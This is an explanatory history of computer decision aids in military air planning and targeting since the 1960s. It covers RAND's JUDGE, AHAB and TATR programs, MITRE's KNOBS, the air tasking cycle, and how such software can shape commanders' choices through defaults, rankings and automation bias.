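# AI Decision Aids in Military Operational Planning: Target Selection and Campaign Design since the 1970s

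## How military operations are planned and where software enters

In military planning, a decision aid is a program that informs, ranks, drafts or checks a choice that a person formally makes. That person may be a targeting officer picking the airfields to bomb tomorrow, or a general choosing between two plans for the same offensive. Armed forces have been building such programs for about half a century. TATR, which the American research institute RAND wrote in the early 1980s, ranked enemy airfields for attack. The Maven Smart System, which US headquarters use in 2026, combines intelligence data, machine detections and the targeting workflow.

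In each case a person has the final say, at least formally. *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats this as a legal requirement: a program's output may inform the decision that a person or object is a lawful target, but a human must make that judgment. Assessing how far the recommendations have actually changed what commanders and staffs decided requires some knowledge of how staffs plan, because software can enter that work at many points and its effect depends on where it enters.

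### Levels of war

Military writers sort decisions in war into three levels. In the U.S. Air Force's basic doctrine publication, *AFDP 1*, the strategic level covers why a conflict occurs and the means used to fight it. The operational level covers which courses of action the forces take, in what order and for how long. The tactical level covers how the forces produce their effects. Campaigns belong to the operational level, where commanders arrange battles and strikes to serve a strategic aim.

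According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998), the same target can be tactical, operational or strategic, and neither its location nor the type of aircraft or bomb determines which. A commander might well choose the same aim points on an enemy airfield for two different purposes. He may want to crater the runway to close it for two hours so that a single raid can get past, or he may want that airfield and thirty others shut for the first week of the war because the ground offensive cannot start while enemy aircraft are flying.

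Choosing the next day's targets is therefore partly campaign design. Specialists called targeteers start from the commander's objectives and work down to a list of targets. Sorties are scarce, so those flown against runways can't be used against bridges that day, and after a few weeks the accumulated lists largely make up the air campaign. Two planners who agree on the objective can still disagree about whether to strike fuel depots before runways. Any program that ranks targets relies on assumptions about such priorities, whether or not anyone wrote them down as a view about the campaign.

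### The air planning cycle

Callero, Waterman and Kipps (1984), in *TATR*, divided the daily planning of air attacks into four steps, and the division still serves.

First, intelligence analysts build the target file. They turn raw reports and photographs into records of potential targets, with each one's type, location, recent movements, estimated capability and links to other units. For an airfield, they also record the aircraft, maintenance facilities and fuel storage. The records go out of date quickly because enemy forces move and bombing damages the targets. In the early 1980s, the US Air Force kept part of its file on a computer and the rest on paper.

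Targeteers then judge the military value of the candidate targets, choose among them, decide what effect they want on each, and estimate which weapons, and how many, would produce the desired level of damage, a step called weaponeering. Every target must also qualify as a military objective under the law of war. The targeteers produce a prioritized target list, usually for the next day, and a second list of air defences to suppress first. The target list is only a recommendation. According to the U.S. Air Force guide of 1998, targeteers nominate targets and do not direct operations.

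Callero and colleagues thought computers had helped little with this second step because it relies on human judgment, which has no fixed structure to program. They still chose it for their own program because it could be separated from the other steps and because a working aid would meet a need. Expert targeteers were scattered across peacetime postings, and the officers doing the work when a war broke out could not be expected to have much experience in wartime planning.

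In the third step, planners assign forces. They match targets to units, aircraft and munitions, and assemble strike packages that may include escorts, jamming aircraft and reconnaissance aircraft as well as bombers. All of these aircraft must meet their tankers on time. In the last step, planners turn the agreed plan into an air tasking order, which assigns missions to each unit.

Later doctrine adds a stage for setting objectives at the front and one for assessing damage at the back, which feeds the next list. It also moves weaponeering out of target selection and puts it with the assignment of aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, give the timetable in current US joint doctrine, which assumes that building the target file never stops:

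| Stage | Hours before the flying day begins | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72 to 60 | Air operations directive |
| Select targets | 60 to 36 | Prioritised target list |
| Choose weapons, assign aircraft | 48 to 18 | Master air attack plan |
| Write the orders | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order |

Even when everything works, three or four days pass between a commander's guidance and the strike that carries it out. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War. According to one eyewitness, it repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he wanted a few dozen known targets moved up the list and could not get them into the next day's order. Dynamic targeting is a faster process for targets that turn up too late for the daily plan, but it depends on a small number of aircraft held on alert.

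Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could help most with assigning aircraft and managing the target list, which staffs have recently kept in spreadsheets and slides. A planner with an old copy of a spreadsheet may not know that a target has moved to the no-strike list. For assigning aircraft, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to the routing algorithms of parcel companies. The comparison seems fair for scheduling, but parcel companies do not choose their delivery addresses the way military planners choose targets. Scheduling software affects target selection only when there are too few aircraft, because its rule for dropping missions then determines which targets are dropped.

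### Choosing a course of action

Alongside the daily cycle, staffs run a broader process to produce the plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) lists seven steps. A commander starts the planning, and the staff analyses the mission. The staff then develops several courses of action (candidate plans for reaching the objective) and wargames each one by asking what the enemy and the environment might do to it. The staff scores each course of action against criteria drawn from the commander's intent, compares the scores, and presents the candidates with a recommendation. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the orders. Targeteers work from the objectives this process produces.

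When commanders approve a plan, they mostly see what their staff has drafted, as they did long before computers. A program that drafts courses of action does the work of a junior planner and has the same kind of influence, which is considerable but hard to detect from the signed order.

According to the same doctrine, planning is often worth more than the plan it produces. If so, a staff that receives a finished draft might miss some of the understanding it would have gained by writing one, and comparing that draft with a plan the staff wrote itself would not reveal the loss.

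### What the programs do, and what "AI" has meant

The ICRC defines decision support systems broadly, as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations or predictions inform human decisions. A well-known scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divides automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. For planning software it is more useful to sort by what lands on the user's desk:

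- A detector finds things, for instance vehicles in drone video, and so adds entries to the target file.
- A ranker puts existing candidates in order.
- A generator drafts something new, such as a course of action or a schedule of missions.
- A critic looks for faults in a plan that people have made. It might flag a strike timed to arrive before the aircraft that are supposed to suppress the defences.
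- A simulator predicts what would happen if a force carried out a given plan.

Many programs do more than one of these. TATR, for example, both ranked targets and projected the results of attacking them.

The term "artificial intelligence" is a poor guide to what a program does, because people have applied it to whatever technique was new. In the 1980s it mostly meant expert systems, which apply if-then rules that programmers obtain from human specialists. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of that decade contained them. The term also covered search, in which a program tries combinations of actions until it finds a sequence that reaches a goal, and probability models, which calculate how likely one event is given others. In the 2010s it shifted to image recognition, in which a program learns from labelled pictures, and later to language models, which learn from very large amounts of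 text and generate new text.

Each technique needs different inputs, which partly explains where it entered the planning process. Rules need an expert who can explain their reasoning, and search needs actions whose conditions and effects someone can state exactly. Probability models need numbers for how strongly one thing affects another, and in war these are often guesses. Image recognition needs labelled images, so it entered planning at the target file. Language models can work from the orders, briefings and reports that staffs already produce.

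The techniques also differ in how much a user can check. An officer can read a rule and object to it, but nobody can do that with the millions of learned numbers inside an image classifier.

### Five ways to shape a decision

A decision aid can limit the options that planners consider. A staff that receives three machine-drafted courses of action may never write a fourth. Override rates, the share of recommendations that users reject or alter, are nearly useless for detecting this because they cover only the options that the program recommended. A better test is to give the same problem to staffs with and without the program and compare the range of plans they consider.

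Software can set the default. PetroWiki, an engineering encyclopedia, reproduces a revised form of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of human-machine interaction. It runs from a computer that suggests options to one that proposes a single option, then one that acts if a person approves, and then one that acts unless a person objects. The last two differ only in what happens when an officer does nothing. Override rates are relevant here, especially if an experimenter changes the default and checks whether people's final choices change with it.

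Software can rank the nominated targets. Suppose a headquarters has a hundred targets and enough sorties for forty. Even if planners reject none of them, the ranking can determine which are struck that day, because those below fortieth place have to wait. Researchers could measure this effect directly by giving groups of planners the same targets in different random orders. If that isn't possible, they could compare the software's ranking with the list that crews flew and count the targets that people moved above or below the cutoff.

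Software can leave planners less time to think. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that leaders who see how fast it runs will underestimate the people and hours that judgment still takes. They also note that a staff could spend the saved time reviewing plans and exploring alternatives, so the effect could go either way. Researchers could log the minutes spent on each decision to see which happened, and track error rates to see whether it did any harm.

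Software can also hide assumptions. A ranking contains weights, a simulator contains a theory of how the enemy reacts, and a classifier trained on European scenes may miss tanks in a desert while reporting high confidence. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* traces this kind of influence back to the choice to invest in one system over another, long before anyone uses it. This influence is probably the hardest of the five to measure. To test for it, a researcher can change one assumption, see whether the decision changes, and ask the users whether they knew the assumption existed.

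Two measures, adoption and outcomes, apply to all of these. Adoption comes first because a program that no staff opened cannot have changed any decisions, though a count of licences or accounts is weak evidence that a staff relied on one. Outcomes, such as targets destroyed, civilians harmed or days saved, matter most but are the easiest to misread. Weather, crews and the enemy also affect them, so a good result is little evidence of the program's effect without some comparison to planning without it.

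### Agreement, influence and automation bias

The most common statistic about decision aids is how often users agree with them, but agreement alone is weak evidence of an aid's effect. If officers accept 90 of 100 recommended targets but would have picked 85 of those 90 anyway, the program changed five decisions. The problem is worse for expert systems because their builders set out to copy specialists' reasoning, so a high rate of agreement with those specialists shows that the copying worked.

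One way around this is to have people answer before they see any advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked participants to identify a target, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. Any switch may reflect the advice's influence, and comparing the two sources helps separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of receiving any advice. The design cannot detect effects that occur before the first answer, such as a narrowed set of options. People may also stick to an answer because they have already given it.

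Comparing aided work with unaided work avoids both difficulties. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a medical experiment of this kind, in which the same participants prescribed with correct computer advice in some scenarios, incorrect advice in others and no advice in the rest. Compared with no advice, correct advice reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%.

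Only the second of those effects is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different choice. A formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describes using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where they act on a wrong recommendation. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example. On their account, its Aegis system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the output and shot the aircraft down.

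To identify automation bias in a decision, one has to know the right answer and what other evidence the person had at the time. An experimenter knows both, but a headquarters at war often learns neither. A low override rate in the field could therefore result from automation bias, a good program, or officers having no other evidence.

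## Decision aids before expert systems, 1967–1980

Before programmers tried to copy how targeteers reason, researchers at RAND asked officers to assign a number to how much they wanted each possible outcome, then had a computer choose the action. Decision theory calls these numbers utilities. The computer calculated each action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It then chose the action with the highest total.

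Miller, Kaplan and Edwards (1967), in *JUDGE* (Judged Utility Decision Generator), applied this rule to close air support, the air attacks that ground troops request. The Air Force's Direct Air Support Center had a limited number of sorties and had to answer each request without knowing what would come in later. Nearly all requesters gave their requests priority "1", so the priority numbers were useless. In exercises, they also listened to the radio net and stopped asking when no aircraft were free, so higher headquarters never heard about those targets. Miller and colleagues wanted troops to send more requests and the center to choose among them by value.

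### How JUDGE chose

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four sorties are left when a request comes in to attack a truck column. An officer values destroying the column at 80. Each sortie has a 50% chance of destroying it, so two have a 75% chance between them and three have 87.5%. There is also a 50% chance that one more request will arrive before dark, for a target worth 160 that is just as hard to destroy.

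| Aircraft sent now | Expected value now | Expected value of aircraft held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 4 | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The best choice is to send two aircraft. If the chance of another request falls to one in ten, aircraft on the ground lose most of their value and the best choice becomes three. If the officer had valued the trucks at 30, with the later request still an even chance, the best choice would be one. The number of aircraft still depends on the officer's judgment, but he does not choose it directly.

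JUDGE did the same sum on a larger scale. For a target of value *v*, and a chance *p* that a single aircraft succeeds, the expected value of sending *x* aircraft is *v*(1 − (1 − *p*)ˣ). Let *W*(*n*, *t*) be the expected value of having *n* sorties left with *t* hours to go. The program picks the *x* that maximises

*v*(1 − (1 − *p*)ˣ) + *W*(*n* − *x*, *t*).

The difference *W*(*n*, *t*) − *W*(*n* − *x*, *t*) is the value of holding *x* sorties for later requests. Calculating it requires a forecast of how often requests will arrive and how valuable they will be. The program treats requests as arriving at random around a known average rate, and works backwards from the end of the day, when an unused sortie is worth nothing. The value of holding sorties rises when requests are frequent or aircraft are scarce, and falls as time runs out.

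The model simplified the problem drastically. It treated all aircraft as interchangeable and required the center to answer each request at once, so the center could not hold a marginal request for ten minutes to see what else came in. Errors in the forecast had a modest effect. In a simulation with 12 requests an hour, a rule based on a forecast of 6 scored 78.9 points, compared with 83.4 for a rule based on the correct forecast. When demand is unexpectedly high, the stock of sorties drops quickly, which raises the value of each remaining sortie.

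### Testing JUDGE on officers and students

For their field study, Miller and colleagues recruited 17 Air Force forward air controllers and air liaison officers at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico. In a three-hour session, the officers worked through two short periods of an imaginary battle in Southeast Asia. They had 40 sorties for each period, with 18 targets in one and 22 in the other. They went through each period twice, once deciding how many aircraft to send against each target and once only giving each target a value relative to a standard target worth 100. A computer later used those values to decide how many aircraft to send against each target.

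The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0% was a first-come, first-served rule (four aircraft to every target until none were left) and 100% was the best possible allocation by someone who knew every request in advance. The officers averaged 45% in one period and 51% in the other. JUDGE averaged between 86% and 91%, depending on the period and on which forecast of target values it used. One officer did slightly worse than the first-come, first-served rule in the first period. One of the researchers, who knew the targets and the scoring rules, also tried the task by hand and did about as well as the officers.

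These scores depend on each officer's own target values, which are exactly what JUDGE maximises. The study therefore shows that a computer is much better than an officer at the arithmetic that follows from his values, but not that JUDGE sent aircraft to the right targets. The officers disagreed a good deal about which targets were right. In one group, the average correlation between two officers' values was only 0.24 in the first period. If JUDGE had been in use, choosing which officer supplied the values would have been a large part of the decision.

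Miller and colleagues knew this. They would have liked to score target values against a goal such as winning the war, but nobody knew how to derive the values from that goal, and anyone who did could replace the officers' judgments with calculated values. They concluded that no external test of a command system is possible, and that researchers can only check whether its decisions are coherent. This conclusion seems too strong, because a war game with a live opponent, though an imperfect test, could at least show whether troops supported by one method held their ground more often.

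*JUDGE* (Miller, Kaplan and Edwards, 1969) repeated the comparison in a laboratory, with more training and longer battles. The participants were fourteen army cadets from the University of California at Los Angeles, because Air Force officers were not available for long enough. The cadets worked two hours a day over eight weeks. They handled four simulated six-hour periods, each with between 52 and 68 targets, and completed every period twice with each method.

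JUDGE again scored about 90%. Miller and colleagues put the cadets' own dispatching at 40%, but the eight averages they report range from 20% to 43%, with a mean of about 30%. The gap looks smaller without the rescaling. As a share of the best possible total, JUDGE scored 92% to 98%, the cadets 68% to 79%, and even first come, first served 52% to 67%.

In the laboratory study, the researchers also tried to find out where the advantage came from. They gave the cadets their own earlier values, explained the scoring in full, and asked them to dispatch aircraft for the highest score. The cadets averaged about 53%, which closed roughly 40% of the gap. Miller and colleagues attribute this improvement to separating the judgment of value from the calculation, though some of it may have come from telling the cadets what the score rewarded. Most of the gap remained, and it is hard to attribute that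 part to anything but the calculation.

Putting values on targets also made people more consistent. When a cadet saw the same targets a second time, his two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.91, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for the numbers of aircraft he chose by hand.

Neither study provides much evidence about influence on a commander, because nobody in them received a recommendation. The computer converted values into dispatches, and no officer could override it. An officer who wanted to send six aircraft and saw JUDGE propose two might have changed his mind, or changed the target's value until JUDGE proposed six. The lack of an override was partly a matter of design. Miller and colleagues' 1967 division of labour for command systems left judgments of value and probability to people and the choice among actions to machines. Under that plan, JUDGE would have been more than a decision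 aid, since the officer would no longer have made the final choice, even formally.

### AHAB and the commander's attitude to risk

JUDGE treats an even chance of 160 points as equal to a guaranteed 80, though many commanders would not. RAND's AHAB program, which helped a commander plan a strike on a Warsaw Pact airfield whose aircraft sat in protective shelters, took this into account. Neu (1974) presented the program in *Attacking Hardened Air Bases (AHAB)*, a user's guide for tactical air commanders.

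The commander first entered information about the base into AHAB, along with his estimates of several uncertain quantities. He then entered how much weight he put on four results: how long the runway stayed closed, how many shelters and how many enemy aircraft the raid destroyed, and how many of his own aircraft he lost. AHAB had a probabilistic model for each result. It calculated the number of craters on the runway, for example, from the number of aircraft assigned to the runway and their tactics. Because it drew outcomes at random, the same plan could turn out well in one draw and badly in the next.

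To compare such plans, AHAB used a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which represents preferences between gambles as well as between certain outcomes. In an invented example, one raid is sure to close the runway for six hours, and another has an even chance of closing it for fourteen hours or not at all. If the commander finds them equally good, they have the same utility to him. With no closure set at 0 and fourteen hours at 1, the gamble has a utility of 0.5, so six certain hours do too. He is risk-averse, because he values six certain hours as much as a gamble that averages seven. Enough answers of this kind trace out a curve, which the computer can use to choose between plans with uncertain results.

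But the utility curve depends on the campaign. If a ground offensive needs the runway closed for ten hours, closing it for six is nearly worthless, and the same cautious commander should take the gamble. A utility function for one airfield therefore reflects much of the operational plan, and a commander would have to answer the questions again when the plan changed. AHAB's treatment of utility also drew attention inside RAND. Within the year, Farquhar (1974) critiqued the program and suggested changes in *Recommendations for Improving AHAB*.

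### Navy, Army and Air Force work

In a five-year programme, the Office of Naval Research paid several contractors to develop decision aids for naval task force commanders and their staffs. The programme combined decision analysis with computer graphics, databases and mathematical models of combat. One product, a strike timing aid from the company Analytics, predicted the outcome of an air strike from a model of the engagement. Evaluators compared the full prototype with its separate components.

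The Army Research Institute commissioned a broader study of what computers could do for a commander and his staff. In *Applications of Adaptive Programming Technology (APT) to Command Group Training*, Shaket, Ben-Bassat and colleagues (1978) reviewed a list of possible uses and recommended an aid for a division's intelligence officer, who has to work out from many reports what the enemy is doing. The aid would help the officer assess the situation before anyone compares actions, an earlier step than JUDGE or AHAB addressed.

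Routine air planning, meanwhile, had hardly changed. Sowa's *The Computer Assisted Air Tasking Order Preparation System* describes how Air Force combat planners in South Korea still prepared the air tasking order by hand in July 1981. This took about 20 hours, and units needed another 10 to receive the order and get their aircraft ready, so a commander had to divide up his aircraft 30 hours before they flew. The computer projects then under way did not address this manual work. Sowa, a major on the planning staff, proposed a system to automate it, and a colleague had written a demonstration program. Sowa thought that software could cut the 20 hours to about 6, but this was a forecast and had not been measured.

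His plan had officers choose the strategy and targets and used the computer for searches, calculations and displays. In the covering letter, his headquarters complained that manual work had already removed decisions from commanders' control, because other staff sections had taken over targeting and weaponeering while the planners were busy writing the order. If so, a program that made no recommendations could still have changed who chose the targets by reducing the manual work.

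### From utilities to rules

By the late 1970s some researchers thought the mathematics itself was the problem. Shaket and colleagues argued that a commander's staff works in a complex, irregular and only partly known environment that is poorly suited to formulas. Experts' knowledge of it is often qualitative and uncertain. Shaket's group proposed storing that knowledge in a form closer to the way experts express it, and if-then rules were one of the main techniques they described. A rule-based program holds the facts of a case in a workspace and looks for rules whose conditions match them. Each rule it applies changes the workspace, which may allow other rules to apply, until the program reaches a conclusion.

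Shaket and colleagues expected two practical benefits. Experts could correct the stored knowledge without a programmer, and the program could show the reasoning behind a recommendation, which would help an officer judge whether to trust it. JUDGE could also show its arithmetic, but "two aircraft, because the total is 120" gives an officer little to challenge. The two benefits were hopes rather than findings, and Perceptronics, the company describing them, was proposing a five-year development programme. Its design was also less of a break than its argument suggests, because it still used a probability model to combine evidence. Shaket and colleagues listed the difficulty of getting complete and correct knowledge from experts among the main risks.

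Another reason to look beyond utilities was that expected utility helps a planner choose among actions only after someone has listed them. Miller and colleagues wrote in 1967 that they knew nothing abstract about how people come up with the list. JUDGE avoided the problem because its only options were numbers of aircraft, but a staff planning a deployment has to find the bases, routes and supplies before it has any options to compare.

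MITRE, a nonprofit engineering organisation that works mainly for the US Air Force, built a planner for this kind of problem. In *KBS*, Benoit, Lemmon and Slander (1982) traced it to a 1977 project for preparing accurate crisis messages, where they learned that a program could not check a message properly without information about the situation it concerned. They then interviewed military planners, watched them work, and wrote rules from what they learned for a show of force, in which aircraft fly to a threatened friendly country. To avoid classified data, they used American states as countries, with Oregon threatening California and Texas sending the aircraft. A user could make every choice or leave some to the program, ask for an explanation of its choices, and override any decision. KBS was only a demonstration, and Benoit and colleagues recommended running a fuller version alongside existing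 methods in a military exercise.

RAND made the same turn with its airfield targeting program TATR, for which RAND drew on professional Air Force targeteers.

A separate MITRE group began KNOBS, short for Knowledge-Based System, in 1978. Engelman, Berg and Bischoff introduced it in *KNOBS* (1979) as an experimental planner for tactical air missions. The Air Force's Rome Air Development Center later took over the funding. According to Katz in *Artificial Intelligence at MITRE*, it started as a simple rule-based program and grew more complicated as its builders wanted it to do more. By 1985 it combined rules with frames, records that group the facts about one thing, such as an aircraft or a base. It could also answer questions typed in English.

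KNOBS planned using constraints, which are conditions that the parts of a plan must satisfy together. Katz describes the method most clearly for KNEECAP, a planner for Space Shuttle crews that MITRE derived from KNOBS. The user proposed a value for one item in the plan, and the program checked it against the constraints and explained any failure. It could also list the acceptable choices in order of preference or fill in the rest of the plan. A planner using this method could choose each item and learn at once what was wrong with it, whereas JUDGE's officers supplied values and never saw the resulting dispatches. But planners were presumably tempted from the start to let the program finish the plan.

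## RAND's airfield targeting program, 1981–1984

TATR (tactical air target recommender) ranked enemy airfields and picked the parts of each airfield to hit. RAND wrote most of it in a programming language called ROSIE (Rule-Oriented System for Implementing Expertise). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, paid for both.

ROSIE was a general-purpose language. Fain, Gorlin and colleagues traced it to a series of earlier artificial intelligence projects (*The ROSIE Language Reference Manual*, 1981). Waterman, Anderson and colleagues planned it for subjects that experts understand but that lack a useful mathematical model (*Design of A Rule-Oriented System for Implementing Expertise*, 1979). Waterman and Hayes-Roth compared it with seven other tools by using each to build an assistant for locating and containing a chemical spill (*An investigation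 of tools for building expert systems*, 1982).

Kipps, Florman and Sowizral (1987) write in *The New ROSIE Reference Manual and User's Guide* that ROSIE's main purpose is to help programmers acquire knowledge from experts, which is why its rules look like English. A targeteer who had never programmed could follow a line of TATR such as "let EXCELLENT be the rating for aircraft at that airfield", but changing it was harder. TATR's menu had an option for editing the rules, with a warning that the user had to know how to edit files in ROSIE.

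### Getting rules from targeteers

Knowledge engineering meant putting specialists' knowledge into a program. In *Toward an Expert Aid for Tactical Air Targeting*, Callero, Gorlin and colleagues (1981) thought it suited targeting because targeteers' knowledge was hard to program by ordinary means and there was no standard approach to targeting. The Air Force could also experiment with the knowledge once it was in a program. The researchers set out to test whether an expert system would improve targeting. They had written an early version of their system, TATR, in the first version of ROSIE and were moving to the second.

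The researchers first collected rules of thumb in long discussions with experienced Air Force targeteers. They wrote these out more precisely, took them back to the targeteers, and revised them until there was enough agreement to start programming. Selected targeteers then used the program, and the researchers worked their observations into the next version.

Callero and colleagues thought this repetition was unavoidable, because experts often have incomplete or inconsistent knowledge and have trouble putting it into words. A targeteer might say that aircraft parked in the open make a good target. To turn that into a rule, the programmer has to specify how many aircraft, and out of how many. When the targeteer sees the results, he may realise that he meant something else.

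But if no standard approach existed, the rules partly reflected which targeteers RAND happened to consult. The officers who valued targets for JUDGE had disagreed a good deal, and there is no obvious reason targeteers in 1981 would have agreed more. In their final report, Callero and colleagues do not say how many targeteers took part or how they settled disagreements. They hoped TATR would make targeting more regular and could become the main document recording the Air Force's targeting doctrine. If it had, it would have influenced decisions even when targeteers ignored its recommendations, because new targeteers would have learned targeting from its rules.

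### The version of 1982

The version that Callero and colleagues described in January 1982 relied mostly on arithmetic. It calculated a threat index for each airfield by multiplying the number of aircraft of each type based there by a value for that type, an adjustment for distance, and a figure for the airfield's working condition, then adding up the results. It compared possible attacks by dividing the threat that each would remove by the number of attacking aircraft needed. The researchers called this the achieve ratio.

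The problem was how the program estimated the threat removed. If an attack had at least a 70% chance of destroying its target, the program counted the airfield's whole threat as removed, and otherwise it counted none of it. By default, it also planned to send enough aircraft to reach 70% (80% for runways), so nearly every planned attack counted as removing the whole threat. As a result, the target that took the fewest aircraft to destroy usually had the best ratio at an airfield.

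In a sample run, an airfield called Mirow had a threat index of 2,088. Destroying its munitions sites required three aircraft, or 696 index points per aircraft, and destroying its above-ground fuel tanks required four, or 522 points per aircraft. The program recommended the munitions sites because they required fewer aircraft; the calculation gave munitions no more weight than fuel. The user then reported that only two of the three aircraft had reached the target, which lowered the chance of destruction to 57%. The program therefore treated the attack as a complete failure, and Mirow's index was still 2,088 the next day.

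Callero and colleagues were unhappy with this version too. They thought its formulas were probably too simple to represent real situations. They also worried that it overstated how well anyone could validly quantify enemy operations, and that targeteers in practice still relied on qualitative judgment. Other targeteers who reviewed the program had generally agreed with its approach, though.

### How the final version built a plan

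The August 1984 version replaced the achieve ratio with qualitative ratings and a more detailed model of how an airfield works. It built a plan in six steps.

The program began by rating the parts of every airfield as targets, such as fuel tanks, munitions stores, maintenance shelters and taxiways. The possible ratings were excellent, very good, good and unrecommended. A target generally had to be both critical to the airfield and vulnerable to attack to get one of the top three. The ratings also depended on the target's current condition and how quickly the enemy could repair it.

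The rule for aircraft depended on how many were parked in the open:

| Share of the airfield's aircraft in the open | Rating |
|---|---|
| Over 25% | Excellent |
| Over 20% | Very good |
| Over 15% | Good |
| 15% or less | Unrecommended |

In the sample database, 10 of the 70 aircraft at airfield 2 (14%) were in the open, so the rule did not recommend them as a target. One more aircraft in the open would have raised the rating to good. A targeteer could easily challenge this rule, because it rates three exposed aircraft out of ten as excellent and ten out of 150 as not recommended, even though the ten are probably the better target.

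A user who can read a rule still may not be able to predict what the program will recommend. At airfield 3, 25 of 70 aircraft stood in the open, which the rule rates as excellent, but the program did not recommend aircraft as a target there. The database marked them as not vulnerable, so another rule presumably took precedence.

The second step was weaponeering. For each recommended target, TATR found the combinations of aircraft, munitions and tactics that were feasible and allowed by policy in the forecast weather. It then estimated how many aircraft each combination would need to do the damage the user wanted, again 70% by default. In the third step, it formed a strike package from the option with the lowest expected losses. The 1982 version had chosen the option with the fewest aircraft.

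In the fourth step, TATR calculated how many sorties the enemy would lose if the attacks worked. It then ranked the airfields by that loss, largest first, and displayed the list. In the last step, the user could revise the plan by adding or removing airfields, changing the targets or the force, or asking the program to project the results several days ahead. Any of these changes could make TATR repeat earlier steps.

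### Calculating the loss of sorties

TATR treated an airfield as limited by whatever it had least of. Callero and colleagues give the example of an airfield with enough aircraft for 110 sorties, enough munitions for 120, enough fuel for 100 and enough maintenance capacity for 150. Everything else can support at least 140. The airfield can then fly

min(110, 120, 100, 150) = 100 sorties.

With some invented damage, the same numbers show what follows for choosing targets:

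| Destroyed | Aircraft | Munitions | Fuel | Maintenance | Sorties possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 | 120 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| A fifth of maintenance capacity | 110 | 120 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| A fifth of the fuel | 110 | 120 | 80 | 150 | 80 |
| A fifth of the fuel and a third of the munitions | 110 | 80 | 80 | 150 | 80 |

The attack on maintenance achieves nothing because the airfield has more maintenance capacity than it can use. The attack on munitions adds nothing to the attack on fuel. The main exception in TATR was that some attacks also destroyed aircraft, because under the program's assumptions maintenance took place in shelters and hangars with aircraft inside, and aircraft would be standing in the munitions loading area.

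This model is much better than counting the whole airfield as destroyed or untouched, but it depends heavily on good intelligence. If the airfield in the example had fuel for 130 sorties, its aircraft would limit it to 110. Destroying a fifth of the fuel would leave enough for 104, so the attack would prevent 6 sorties instead of the 20 TATR had projected.

The length of the projection also matters. Callero and colleagues printed a sample session in which TATR recommended attacking three targets at airfield 2. It rated the hardened munitions bunkers and fuel tanks excellent and the munitions loading area only good. Attacking all three would take 14 aircraft and reduce enemy sorties by 14 over two days. Attacking the loading area alone would take four aircraft and achieve the same reduction, because it would probably destroy four parked aircraft. The airfield had between five and seven days'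 supply of both fuel and munitions, so losing most of its hardened stores would not reduce sorties within two days, though it might have reduced them greatly over a week. The ratings took more into account than the projection did, and the user had to notice when the two disagreed.

### Reading the target list

A second sample list covers the same four airfields. The first three number columns come from Callero and colleagues. The last is the total number of aircraft in the strike packages.

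| Airfield, in TATR's order | Sorties in two days before attack | After attack | Reduction | Attacking aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 211 | 429 | 24 |
| 2 | 292 | 154 | 138 | 28 |
| 4 | 190 | 92 | 98 | 13 |
| 3 | 288 | 272 | 16 | 18 |

Callero and colleagues warn that a targeteer may want to change this order, because 98 sorties from airfield 4 could be more of a threat than 138 from airfield 2. TATR counted all sorties equally, whatever aircraft flew them. Its database listed one of the two enemy aircraft types at 1.8 times the value of the other, but TATR did not use that value in the ordering.

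In this list, using it would probably not have moved airfield 4 ahead, since airfield 2 had a larger share of the more valuable type. A better reason to prefer airfield 4 is that attacking it removes about 7.5 sorties per attacking aircraft, compared with about 4.9 at airfield 2. A commander with 40 aircraft could attack airfields 1 and 4 in full, but not both 1 and 2. The 1982 version had divided by the number of attacking aircraft, so when the researchers dropped the achieve ratio, the ranking no longer accounted for how many aircraft each attack required.

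### Where TATR could have influenced a targeteer

Callero and colleagues' 1984 report lists potential benefits of TATR, such as training new targeteers and keeping attack plans up to date. It reports no comparison of targeteers working with and without TATR, so it did not test the 1981 hypothesis that an expert system would improve targeting. TATR's design does show where the system was likely to have influence.

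TATR gave users a complete default plan before they had made one of their own, and the sample session shows how much this could matter. The default plan sent 48 aircraft against two airfields to prevent 420 sorties. The user tried dropping some targets, checked the projected results, and added an airfield that TATR had left out. The revised plan used 31 aircraft to prevent 419 sorties.

The developers wrote this demonstration themselves, so it is not evidence of how real targeteers would have behaved. It does show that a user could override TATR without much difficulty, and that a hurried user who accepted the default would have committed 17 more aircraft for one extra sortie over the two days. Some of those aircraft would have hit fuel and munitions stores, which might have helped later.

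The default list also affected which airfields a user considered. In that session, TATR left out airfields 2 and 4, each with a projected loss of 14 sorties, and included airfield 3, with 18. The user saw those two only after choosing the menu option for adding airfields. The other sample list had the same starting capacities but showed projected losses of 138 sorties at airfield 2 and 98 at airfield 4. The two runs evidently used different settings or rules, since they also assumed different loss rates for the attackers. Someone who read only one of the lists could not have known how much the projections depended on those settings.

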